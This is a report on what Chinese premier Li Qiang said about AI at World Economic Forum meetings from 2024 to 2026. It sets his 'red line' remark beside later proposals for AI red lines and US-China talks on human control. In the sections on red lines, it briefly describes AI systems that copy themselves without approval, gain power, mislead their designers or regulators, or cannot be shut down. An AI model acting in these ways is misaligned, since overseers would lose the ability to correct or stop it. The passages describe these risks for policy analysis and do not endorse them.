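# Li Qiang's World Economic Forum speeches on AI and technology governance

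## What did Li Qiang say about AI at Davos in January 2024?

At the World Economic Forum (WEF) in Davos in January 2024, Chinese premier Li Qiang said that artificial intelligence (AI) development needs a "red line", a limit that nobody may cross. The remark made headlines abroad. Li has been premier, the head of China's government, since March 2023, and regularly speaks at meetings of the WEF, a Swiss-based foundation that convenes political and business leaders. He talks mostly about trade, growth and foreign investment there, and only a little about AI.

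Li had never worked in the central government before becoming premier. He served under Xi Jinping, now China's top leader, in Zhejiang province in the 2000s and ran Shanghai as its Communist Party secretary from 2017 to 2022. A premier directs the State Council, China's cabinet, which must "resolutely implement" the decisions of the Party's Central Committee. Legislators added that duty to the law governing the council two months after Davos. *NPC 2024* (Changhao, 2024), an annotated translation of the law, describes the addition as more symbolic than practical because the Party already dominated the government. Li can therefore explain AI policy and fill in details, but Xi would normally announce a new national position.

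The WEF's best-known meeting takes place each January in Davos, in the Swiss Alps. According to Feingold's *In pictures* (2024), close to 3,000 people from 120 countries attended in 2024. Summer Davos, officially the Annual Meeting of the New Champions, takes place in Dalian or Tianjin, China, where the premier speaks as host. Li gave his first WEF address as premier in Tianjin in June 2023. The text, Li's *AMNC23* (2023), mentions AI once, as one of the technologies making conditions more favourable for globalization.

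China set out a formal position on governing AI on 18 October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI to always remain under human control, for governments to test and manage systems according to their level of risk, and for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use the technology. It also calls for developing countries to have a larger say, and supports talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI.

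### The prepared address

Li spoke on 16 January 2024 at a meeting with the theme "Rebuilding Trust". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) put the audience at about 1,500 people. The WEF published his prepared text, roughly 2,000 words in English, as Li's *Davos 2024* (2024). In the first half, Li mainly made five proposals for restoring trust and cooperation between countries. In the second, he promoted the Chinese economy, citing an estimated growth rate of 5.2 percent for 2023 and promising that the Chinese market was "not a risk, but an opportunity".

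Li mentioned AI once, while promoting China's economy. He listed it with cloud computing, big data and blockchain as technologies that China was putting to use at a faster pace. He presented AI as evidence that growth would continue, after citing rising research spending and before giving the number of China's high-tech enterprises, some 400,000. He did not discuss AI's risks or who should govern it.

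The third of the five proposals in Li's prepared text has more bearing on AI, although he did not use the word in it. Li argued that technological change had made countries both competitors and partners, and that they needed to cooperate to keep the competition healthy. He said the fruits of science should benefit everyone "instead of becoming a means to restrict or contain the development of other countries". He asked for an "open, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for science and technology, and for an end to barriers that stop the ingredients of innovation from crossing borders. He named no country, but the obvious target is American export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. His complaint was about access, and he did not suggest that anyone should hold back from building anything.

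Xinhua, China's state news agency, also published the address, in *Full text* (2024). Neither version contains the phrase "red line" or mentions humans controlling machines. The World Economic Forum's press release on the address, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang Lays Out Proposals for Rebuilding Global Trust* (2024), covers the five proposals, the middle class, electric vehicles and foreign investment, but does not mention AI.

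### The answer to Schwab

The remarks that people remember came after the speech, when Li took questions from Klaus Schwab, the WEF's founder and executive chairman. Schwab asked "what role will China play" in the global governance of AI, according to AI Safety in China (2024), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. He also asked about the multilateral system.

Neither the Chinese government nor the WEF seems to have published a transcript of the exchange. The WEF's page for the session, Li's *Davos AM24* (2024), has a video but no text. Written accounts of Li's answer are partial, and their English quotations are presumably an interpreter's or a translator's. Where one account has Li speaking of the progress of "humanity", another has "human civilization".

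*From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024), a WEF round-up, has the fullest quotations from the early part of Li's answer. Whiting's extract begins with Li saying that ChatGPT and similar systems had caused a lot of discussion, and that people loved them but there was also surprise and, in some quarters, fear. He said AI seemed "omnipotent" and people were still getting used to it. He called it a "double-edged sword", like other technologies. Good use could advance civilization and drive an industrial and scientific revolution, he said, but AI also brought risks to "security and ethics". He doesn't specify those risks in any of the accounts.

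Li also said that people must control machines rather than be controlled by them, according to Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024).

Li also said that AI had to go in a direction that favoured human progress, "so there should be a red line in AI development", and that this line "must not be crossed", according to the French news agency AFP's report *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development* (2024). Concordia AI's summary in *AI Safety in China* adds that everyone was to observe the line. AFP's quotation connects the line to the general direction AI should take, while Concordia AI's summary connects it to human control of machines. The second reading would make it a limit on what AI researchers call loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. That reading is much more interesting for AI safety,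 but it depends on how a summary joined two thoughts. Li did not say what would count as crossing the line.

In the rest of his answer, Li said AI should benefit "the overwhelming majority of mankind", in AFP's quotation, and not a small group. He said countries should work together on "good governance" without "camp-based division or confrontation". When Chinese officials object to camps, they usually mean American-led groupings. Li made a similar point in his answer on the multilateral system, saying that China does not ask other countries to pick sides. According to AI Safety in China, he also wanted to give priority to the interests of developing countries.

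Li's only concrete examples were from Shanghai. He mentioned the annual World AI Conference and two expert committees that the city had set up, one for strategic advice on AI and one for AI ethics. Li recalled that the first conference took place in 2018, according to *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That was his first full year as the city's Party secretary.

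### What was new in it

Most of the answer restated the Global AI Governance Initiative in plainer language. The table pairs each point with the nearest passage in that document.

| Li's point at Davos | Nearest passage in the Initiative | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a "double-edged sword" | AI brings "huge opportunities" and "unpredictable risks" | Wording only |
| Humans must control machines | Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | A technical duty of developers becomes a general principle |
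| AI development needs a red line | None | New |
| AI should benefit most of mankind | The goal is "increasing the wellbeing of humanity" | Li added the contrast with a small group |
| Developing countries' interests come first | Developing countries should have more "representation and voice", and help in catching up | Somewhat stronger |
| No division into camps | China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" | Shorter and milder |
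| Shanghai has expert committees | A general call for ethics rules and ethical review | Named examples |

The Initiative contains objections that look a little like red lines. China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' affairs, and it called for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised crime. Those objections concern how people use AI, while a red line "in AI development" suggests a limit on what anyone may build. China also recommended a "gradual approach" and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries" in the Initiative. A red line fits poorly with that recommendation because it binds everybody, which leaves less room for differences.

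Li's answer drew on the Initiative, but the published accounts of what he told Schwab do not include several of its points. Officials could turn some of these into rules, such as managing AI in tiers according to risk and requiring systems that people can review, monitor and trace. In the Initiative, China also called for making AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms and objected to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

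Concordia AI wrote in AI Safety in China that Li had revealed no new policies. The Shanghai committees he mentioned already existed, the first by 2019 and the second by 2022. Concordia AI thought he probably brought them up because he used to run the city. It said he might also have been signalling a special interest in Shanghai's AI work, but called this unclear. That caution seems right, since a former Shanghai Party secretary would naturally use the city as an example of AI governance.

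### A speech or a reply?

Much of the coverage wrongly placed Li's AI remarks in his speech rather than in the question-and-answer session that followed. AFP reported that Li talked about the red line "in a speech", and the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder ran the same wording. Whiting, writing for the WEF, placed the "double-edged sword" passage in Li's "special address". The two published texts of the address rule this out. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of the event describes him answering Schwab's questions "after the address", and Trivium China's *LQ on AI at WEF* (2024) also describes a question-and-answer session.

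The mistake matters when judging how firmly China's government endorsed the words. Officials will have drafted and cleared the prepared address, so its contents, and its omission of AI risk, are a fair guide to what Beijing wanted to say. Li's answer on stage is weaker evidence, but it would be wrong to call it improvised. A Chinese premier's staff would hardly have left him to guess what Schwab might ask, and the answer names two municipal committees, a detail that may have come from a briefing note. "Unscripted" here means only that the words were not in the published text.

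The government's readout is a better test of official backing. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarized the AI answer in part of one sentence, saying that AI should be people-centred and inclusive and benefit all, that there should be "good AI with good governance", and that AI should develop in a direction that helps human civilization. The ministry left out the red line and the remark about humans and machines, so the official record of the answer omits the one idea that was not already in the Initiative. This is limited evidence, because the ministry was condensing a long reply into very little space and also dropped the Shanghai examples and the warning about camps. Still, it would be strange for the ministry to cut the red line if Li had meant to announce a policy.

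State media also focused on other topics. Xinhua's same-day report, *Chinese premier says China always be staunch supporter of multilateralism* (2024), opened with his answer to Schwab about multilateralism. Its longer feature the next day, *In Davos, Chinese premier shares view on tackling global challenges* (2024), covered the address in detail and a lunch with the heads of 14 multinational companies, including Intel, but did not mention his answer about AI.

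A year later, on 21 January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also took a question about AI after his Davos address, and this time officials issued a separate readout of the answer, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). By then a Chinese premier had fewer chances to answer questions in public. In March 2024 the government had cancelled the premier's annual news conference for the first time in three decades, as Business Standard reported in *China passes law granting Communist Party more control over cabinet*, and it also cancelled the conferences for the rest of Li's term.

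### Other voices at the same meeting

AI was widely discussed at Davos that week, and two other leaders raised it in their main remarks. Near the start of his speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed the "runaway development" of AI "without guard rails" alongside climate change among "serious, even existential threats", according to the UN's text, *At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*. He was far more alarmed than Li, and also more practical. As Whiting quoted him, he wanted governments to work urgently with technology companies on frameworks for managing risk, and to monitor future harms. He and Li agreed that developing countries needed a larger share of AI's benefits.

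Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke on the same day as Li. She stressed the need to tackle disinformation and polarization, and her remarks on AI were mostly about competitiveness. She called herself a "tech optimist" and said that first movers in a global race would be rewarded. She said Europe must show the way to responsible use of AI and "must up its game", a phrase also quoted in the World Economic Forum's *European Commission President Outlines Vision for Collaboration in Face of Polarization* (2024).

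Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offered the sharpest contrast with a red line. He admitted to some nervousness about the technology, but told a panel that the only way to manage it was to let people use it and correct course step by step, in "a very tight feedback loop".

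## What did he say about AI at the Summer Davos meetings of 2024, 2025 and 2026?

At Summer Davos in Dalian in 2024, Li talked about AI's effect on jobs and inequality. In Tianjin in 2025 he barely mentioned AI, and back in Dalian in 2026 he warned that technology might get out of control. He did not repeat the red line in any of these speeches, which were his next three WEF addresses. All three were prepared and their full texts are public, so they carry more official weight than the answer he gave Schwab on stage.

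### Dalian 2024: jobs, inequality and access

The theme of the June 2024 meeting was "Next Frontiers for Growth", and Li spoke mainly about the weakness of the world economy. The English text, *Address by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the Opening Plenary* (2024), begins with a historical explanation for this weakness. Li argued that steam power, electricity and information technology each set off a surge of growth that faded once its potential was exhausted, and that countries and companies then fought over what already existed. He thought another surge was close, and that "intelligent, green and health technologies" would drive it.

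In his 2024 speech, Li first mentioned AI as one of three examples of new fields of business, along with green energy and biomedicine. In the Chinese half of a bilingual version, *李强总理在第十五届夏季达沃斯论坛开幕式上的致辞【中英】* (2024), he predicted that new sectors would produce several industries worth more than one trillion dollars each. The translators inflated this to "multi-trillion-dollar pillar industries". His examples of strong new industries that China already had were electric vehicles, lithium batteries and solar panels.

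He raised AI's harms near the end of the speech, in the last of four proposals. He said AI, big data and similar technologies would help growth but might also cause "structural unemployment, economic inequality and technology and AI divide". Structural unemployment is joblessness that persists because workers' skills no longer fit the jobs on offer. The AI divide is the gap between countries or groups that have access to AI and those that do not.

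Li wanted countries to coordinate the development of new technologies with their governance, and to update their laws promptly where new industries created "conflicting rules and social risks". He also wanted training for vulnerable groups and better skills for workers in general. Training is the most concrete of these remedies, and each country would have to provide its own. Li offered little in this passage to address the divide between countries beyond the hope that more of them would benefit. His first proposal came closer to addressing this divide. It called for an "open, fair and nondiscriminatory environment" for innovation and criticised the "small yard, high fence" approach, an American phrase for strict controls on a short list of sensitive technologies.

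This is a different kind of worry from the one he had expressed at Davos. Every harm on the 2024 list can come from AI that works as its makers intended. For example, a program that does a clerk's job well may put the clerk out of work. Governments can respond with training and new laws without forbidding anyone to build anything. Li mentioned neither a red line nor human control of machines, though he had raised both five months earlier and Schwab was again among the guests. Although a speech about growth was perhaps not the natural place for them, a government that wanted to promote a red line could easily have used it to do so.

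### Tianjin 2025: a single mention

A year later the theme was "Entrepreneurship for a New Era", but Li spoke mostly about trade. In *China Premier Li Qiang's address to the Annual Meeting* (2025), he said there were more than 1,200 discriminatory trade barriers worldwide in 2024, compared with an average of just over 200 a year before the pandemic. He urged countries to settle disagreements through consultation, and presented China's economy as a source of stability and demand.

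Li gave AI half a line, as one of three examples of Chinese innovation. He said that high-speed railways crossed mountains and rivers, electric vehicles served millions of households and AI was "empowering thousands of industries". In the Chinese half of Li's *李强总理在第十六届夏季达沃斯论坛开幕式上的致辞【中英】* (2025), each example ends in a set phrase that starts with the word "thousand", and the one for AI is an idiom for every line of business rather than a count. Li then said that Chinese technology led the world in many fields, naming two, green energy and advanced manufacturing.

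His next sentence, "China's innovation is open and open-source", has more bearing on AI policy, although it covers all technology. The English version is again stronger than the Chinese, in which Li said that Chinese innovation had marked open and open-source features. The Chinese wording allows for some innovation that is neither open nor open-source. He offered to share Chinese technology and to support joint international research.

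At the 2025 meeting in Tianjin, Li said nothing about AI's risks or about governing it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *Li Qiang Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 16th Annual Meeting* (2025), does not mention AI. Li was still interested in the subject, and a month later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he proposed an international organisation for AI. He and his staff probably regarded Tianjin as the place to talk about trade and Shanghai as the place to talk about AI.

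### Dalian 2026: large numbers and a warning

Li used his speech at the June 2026 meeting, themed "Innovating at Scale", to defend China's technological rise. Chan's *Premier says China's tech advancements an 'opportunity' for the world* (Associated Press, 2026) led with that defence and noted Western complaints that state support gave Chinese industries, including AI, an unfair advantage. Li replied that innovation made Chinese products competitive and that China "cannot afford to give so many subsidies". He also rejected talk of a "China shock 2.0", the fear that a second wave of Chinese competition will hurt industries elsewhere, and preferred the phrase "China opportunity 2.0".

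The Foreign Ministry's English version of Li's *Address by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council* (2026) mentions AI five times, more than any of his earlier WEF texts. Li treated AI first as a source of growth, then as something China gives to the world, and finally as a risk.

He said that China's AI sector had seen "explosive growth" and that the country's daily token use had reached several hundred trillion by the end of May, the highest in the world. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that language models read and write, so daily token use measures how much work people and programs give to the models. Even 100 trillion would come to about 70,000 tokens a day for each of China's 1.4 billion people, roughly a short book each, though automated software presumably accounts for much of that. The figure is evidence of heavy use, but it does not show how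 good the models are.

Li gave no source for the token figure, and the published versions differ. In the Chinese text, *李强在第十七届夏季达沃斯论坛开幕式上的致辞（全文）* (2026), he called the volume "globally leading", which could mean first or among the leaders. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK chose the weaker sense in *Innovation key to China's long-term prospects* (2026), which says daily use passed 100 trillion, "ranking among the highest in the world". RTHK also attributed the tokens to Chinese language models, while Li spoke only of China's token use. He did not explain whether that included foreign models used in China or Chinese models used abroad.

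The second figure supported his claim that China shares its technology. Li said that total global downloads of China's open-source large AI models had passed 10 billion. Specialists usually call these open-weight models. According to the glossary in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, their developers release the trained parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for others to download, modify and run, even if they keep the training data private. The figure counts file transfers and cannot be a number of users, since it exceeds the world's population. One company's servers may fetch the same model many times, and the count does not distinguish between trying a model once and building a business on it. But the count misses people who use an open model through another company's website or app.

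Li discussed the risks in the last part of the speech, on international cooperation. He said technology was advancing faster than ever and becoming less controllable. AI had made innovation far more efficient, he said, and some people spoke of a "Cambrian moment", a reference to the period more than 500 million years ago when most major groups of animals appeared. But he warned that "the risks of losing control and ethical lapses are also mounting", and that without governance to match, "the fallout could be severe". He had not given such a warning in any earlier prepared WEF address. The warning takes up four sentences of a speech of more than 2,000 words.

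Li then pledged that China would keep taking part in the global governance of AI "in a responsible and constructive manner", and would work with others to improve rules, make regulation more effective and reduce risks. He set no deadline and proposed no new institution, and he did not mention the AI organisation he had proposed in Shanghai eleven months earlier.

Li paired the warning about loss of control with a complaint that countries were putting up technological walls and blockades. He concluded from both that only closer cooperation would produce more breakthroughs and deal with the risks. He may well have meant the warning sincerely, but its place in the speech suggests that he included it partly to support the call for openness he had been making since Davos.

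The Foreign Ministry had dropped the red line from its Davos readout, but this time it published the whole passage in English. Xinhua also covered the passage in a short separate report, *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026), with the pledge in the headline and the warning in the final paragraph.

### "Losing control" or "technological runaway"?

The English versions of the warning differ from each other and from the Chinese. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published AFP's translation in *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*.

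| Chinese, translated literally | Foreign Ministry | Xinhua | The Standard (AFP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "technology out of control" (技术失控) | "losing control" | "technological runaway" | "losing control of technology" |
| "very likely to lead to serious consequences" (很可能导致严重后果) | "the fallout could be severe" | "the consequences could be severe" | "there could be serious consequences" |

The key word is 失控 (*shikong*), which literally means to lose control or be out of control. Li did not specify who would lose control. "Losing control" emphasizes the people who lose it and "runaway" the thing that gets away, but the Chinese allows either emphasis. The Foreign Ministry also left out the word "technology", so its phrase seems to concern AI alone. Li's Chinese is broader, because he had just said that AI was speeding up breakthroughs of every kind, and any of those might be the technology that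 gets out of control.

The difference in the second row matters more. In Chinese, Li said that serious consequences were very likely if governance failed to keep up. All three English versions use "could", so foreign readers got a milder warning than Chinese readers.

When Li spoke of things getting out of control, he may have meant what AI safety researchers mean, which is an AI system escaping human control. Or he may have meant that technology is advancing faster than governments can regulate it. AFP leaned towards the second reading and opened its report with the danger of governments being too slow.

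Much of the passage fits AFP's reading. Li began with the speed of technological progress, said the outcome depended on whether governance kept up, and proposed rules and regulation as the solution. He did not mention testing AI systems, keeping humans in charge of them or being able to shut them down. He also listed loss of control alongside ethical lapses, which are usually human failures.

But if "out of control" meant only "poorly regulated", Li would have been saying, circularly, that regulation is falling behind and that the results will be serious if it falls behind. He treated weak governance as what would let a danger cause harm, so the danger itself must be something else. He also said that "uncontrollability" (不可控性) was rising, which is a property of the technology rather than of the authorities. The phrase need not mean an AI that escapes its operators, however. It would also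 cover a pathogen that somebody designed with AI's help, or a cyberattack that spread further than the attackers intended.

Xi's use of the same idea supports a broad reading. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, discussed his speech to the 2026 World AI Conference in its *Forum*. One analysis there notes that Xi had already given a warning in January, when he addressed a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, about future technologies in general. Li's wording in June was just as general, and he was probably following Xi, as a premier normally would. At the conference, Xi applied the term specifically to AI, for the first time as far as the analysts knew. Even then, DigiChina's contributors found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

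Li most likely meant that technology, especially AI, could do harm that nobody could stop, and that slow regulation would make such harm more likely. AI escaping human control would be one such harm, but he gave no examples, so it is impossible to tell whether he had it in mind.

### The four appearances compared

Li raised different risks in 2026 than in 2024. In 2026 he did not mention unemployment or retraining, although The Standard reported that other speakers at the meeting were concerned about job losses. He also asked countries to coordinate development with "security", rather than with governance as he had in 2024. "Development and security" is a stock phrase in Chinese politics, and the Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety.

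The table counts each use of "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the published English texts. The counts in the Chinese texts are slightly lower for the two Dalian speeches, at two in 2024 and four in 2026. The translators rendered "intelligence gap" as "AI divide" in 2024 and "large models" as "major AI models" in 2026.

| Appearance | Meeting theme and main subject | Mentions of AI | AI risks named | Remedies named | Prepared or in reply |
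|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davos, January 2024, address | "Rebuilding Trust"; economic cooperation | 1 | None | None | Prepared |
| Davos, January 2024, answer to Schwab | "Rebuilding Trust"; a question about AI governance | Unknown, as there is no full transcript | Risks to "security and ethics" | A red line, human control of machines, "good governance" | In reply |
| Dalian, June 2024 | "Next Frontiers for Growth"; weak global growth | 3 | Structural unemployment, inequality, AI divide | Coordinating development with governance, updating laws, training workers | Prepared |
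| Tianjin, June 2025 | "Entrepreneurship for a New Era"; trade | 1 | None | None | Prepared |
| Dalian, June 2026 | "Innovating at Scale"; Chinese innovation | 5 | Loss of control, ethical lapses | Better rules, more effective regulation, international cooperation | Prepared |

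## What is the red line, and has anyone drawn it?

Li told Schwab that AI development needs a red line, but in the available accounts he did not say where it should be. Scientists, a Shanghai laboratory, a Chinese standards committee and an international campaign have since tried to be more specific. Some of their lines are fairly clear, but AI developers do not yet have to respect any of them.

### What a usable red line needs

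A usable red line needs a testable threshold, someone to test it, and a consequence for crossing it. "Red line" (*hongxian*) is an ordinary term in Chinese administration, and the standard example, farmland protection, has all three. China wants to keep at least 1.8 billion *mu* of farmland, about 120 million hectares. The central government divides the total among the provinces, surveys the land and holds provincial leaders responsible for shortfalls. Li would have had such a quota as governor of Zhejiang in the 2010s. A Chinese official may simply understand the term as a minimum standard that the authorities are serious about, whereas in English it suggests an ultimatum between rivals.

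AI behaviour is harder to measure than hectares of land. For example, researchers worry about AI systems that copy themselves without permission, because people might be unable to find and shut down every copy. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing, calls for a ban on any AI that could replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This rule is hard to test. A tester who tells a system to copy itself has arguably given approval. One who waits for the system to do it unprompted may see nothing and still not know whether it could. The tester also has to decide how much help to give, such as a spare server or the password to it.

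Studies that set different thresholds for self-replication can disagree about whether AI has crossed the red line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) states its finding in its title. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published milder results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It put most models in a green zone for self-replication and several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in a yellow zone that calls for closer monitoring. Both findings can be right, but a regulator would have to choose one threshold.

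Someone also has to run the test and publish the result. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication but did not release its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models cross any red line. A regulator could stop a developer from releasing a model that fails, but the test has to come before release because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

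### What Li may have meant

Li's words best support the reading that the red line concerns human control of machines. Caixin reported the red line just after his remark about such control, and described him as calling for a "human-oriented principle" in AI development. On this reading, a system that copied itself against its operators' wishes would clearly cross the line.

He may also have meant something broader, since he had mentioned risks to security and ethics. Caixin and Business Recorder both reported that the line was meant to ensure that AI benefits society. This broader reading fits more of his answer but makes a worse red line, because almost any harmful use of AI could count as a breach of ethics, and nobody could say in advance which uses would.

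A third possibility, that Li had China's domestic limits on content in mind, is unlikely, because he wanted everyone to observe the line and can hardly have expected foreign governments to enforce Chinese censorship. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, do call control over politically sensitive content the "core driver" of China's binding AI regulations so far. China has also turned its requirements for AI services into technical standards, including the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November.

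Chinese officials may not separate these meanings as sharply as foreign readers do. China Daily, a state newspaper, described a commentary by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, on the website of China's internet regulator. Wang wrote that a new government-backed framework would guard the "bottom line", a term close in meaning to "red line" in official Chinese. He used the one term for national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

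### A personal view or the government's line?

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's answer at Davos a year later helps show how far Li was speaking for the government. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) reports that he, too, was replying to Schwab. He compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not feel safe accelerating without knowing that the brakes worked. According to the readout from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, he also warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

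Ding went further than Li on who should act. He wanted the United Nations (UN) to play the central role and all countries to help write "strong and effective rules". He cited the UN's experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity. He also said China would not blindly follow other countries' practices and already had robust regulation.

Two senior leaders gave Schwab similar answers a year apart, so it was surely the government's view that AI is dangerous enough to need controls and that countries should agree on them together. But Ding did not use the phrase "red line" in the readout, and his comparison with brakes suggests a different idea, since a driver wants good brakes in order to go faster, while a red line marks somewhere that nobody may drive at all. The phrase may have been Li's own, or his staff's, for a policy that his colleagues described less strictly.

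### Later attempts to be specific

The Beijing scientists met in March 2024, eight weeks after Li's answer, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The 24 signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, according to AI Safety in China. Besides self-copying, they ruled out AI systems that:

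- unduly increase their own power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- can carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about any of these dangers.

Some of these are closer to testable than others. A government could define "serious financial losses" as a sum of money, but it would struggle to measure an "undue" increase in power.

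To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. International auditors would check each country's rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. No government has adopted this penalty. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeated the demand for proof from developers. In July 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines again in a "Shanghai Consensus", which AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* covered.

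In November 2024 Xi and US president Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest of the red lines and the only one that two governments have accepted. It is also the easiest to accept, since presumably neither leader wanted AI to make that decision. The two leaders set up no inspections, and neither country would readily let the other examine how it commands its nuclear weapons.

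Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have come closest to a working system. In their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025, a yellow line gives early warning and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had already explained that models below a yellow line need only basic testing, while models above it need much stricter checks. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on the model's further development or release. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which the framework pairs with two existing tests of biological knowledge and skills. Somebody still has to decide what score on those tests would show that a model lowers the barriers.

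Developers can adopt the framework voluntarily. When the laboratory tested models that month, it found none over the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research and development. Those models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) gives an updated assessment of both dangers, along with persuasion, strategic deception and self-replication.

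The nearest official Chinese equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a standards committee called TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released in September 2025 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. According to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters wanted humans to keep "final decision-making authority" at critical stages of AI systems and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework puts Li's principle of human control in more practical form, but it does not list anything that AI must never be able to do.

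Framework 2.0 is not binding, although parts of it may become so. It proposes grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for this grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

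The most ambitious attempt is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The campaigners left the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats, but gave examples such as AI that people cannot shut down if they lose control of it. They imagined a treaty, national laws to carry it out and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance.

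By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. The campaigners had hoped that countries in the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, would take up the idea. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their June summit but did not mention the process in their texts.

| Attempt | Who would test | Consequence of crossing | Who has to follow it | Position in December 2026 |
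|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing scientists' list, March 2024 | Developers, with international audits of national rules | Loss of access to global markets | Nobody | A proposal, which scientists have since repeated |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Nobody | None stated | The two governments, as a political promise | No known means of checking it |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, July 2025 | Developers that adopt it; the laboratory also runs tests | Possible limits on development or release | Developers that choose to | In use for the laboratory's own tests, with an update in February 2026 |
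| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Evaluators, in a system still to be built | None of its own | Nobody directly | Guidance that may lead to binding standards |
| Global Call, September 2025 | National regulators and an international body | Severe penalties under national law | Nobody until governments agree | No agreement, with the deadline weeks away |

### What Trump and Xi said about human control

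The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, repeatedly discussed controlling AI in 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, Xi and US president Donald Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The first session had taken place by late September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

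Trump's public position was harder to follow. Before his September summit with Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. About a week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

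The Chinese and U.S. governments gave noticeably different accounts of Xi and Trump's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The quoted phrase is nearly identical to wording in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Xinhua did not report that Trump agreed, and mentioned neither guardrails nor military AI.

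Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American version in a television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later described a narrower promise, that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. An AI system choosing a single target might break the first promise but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

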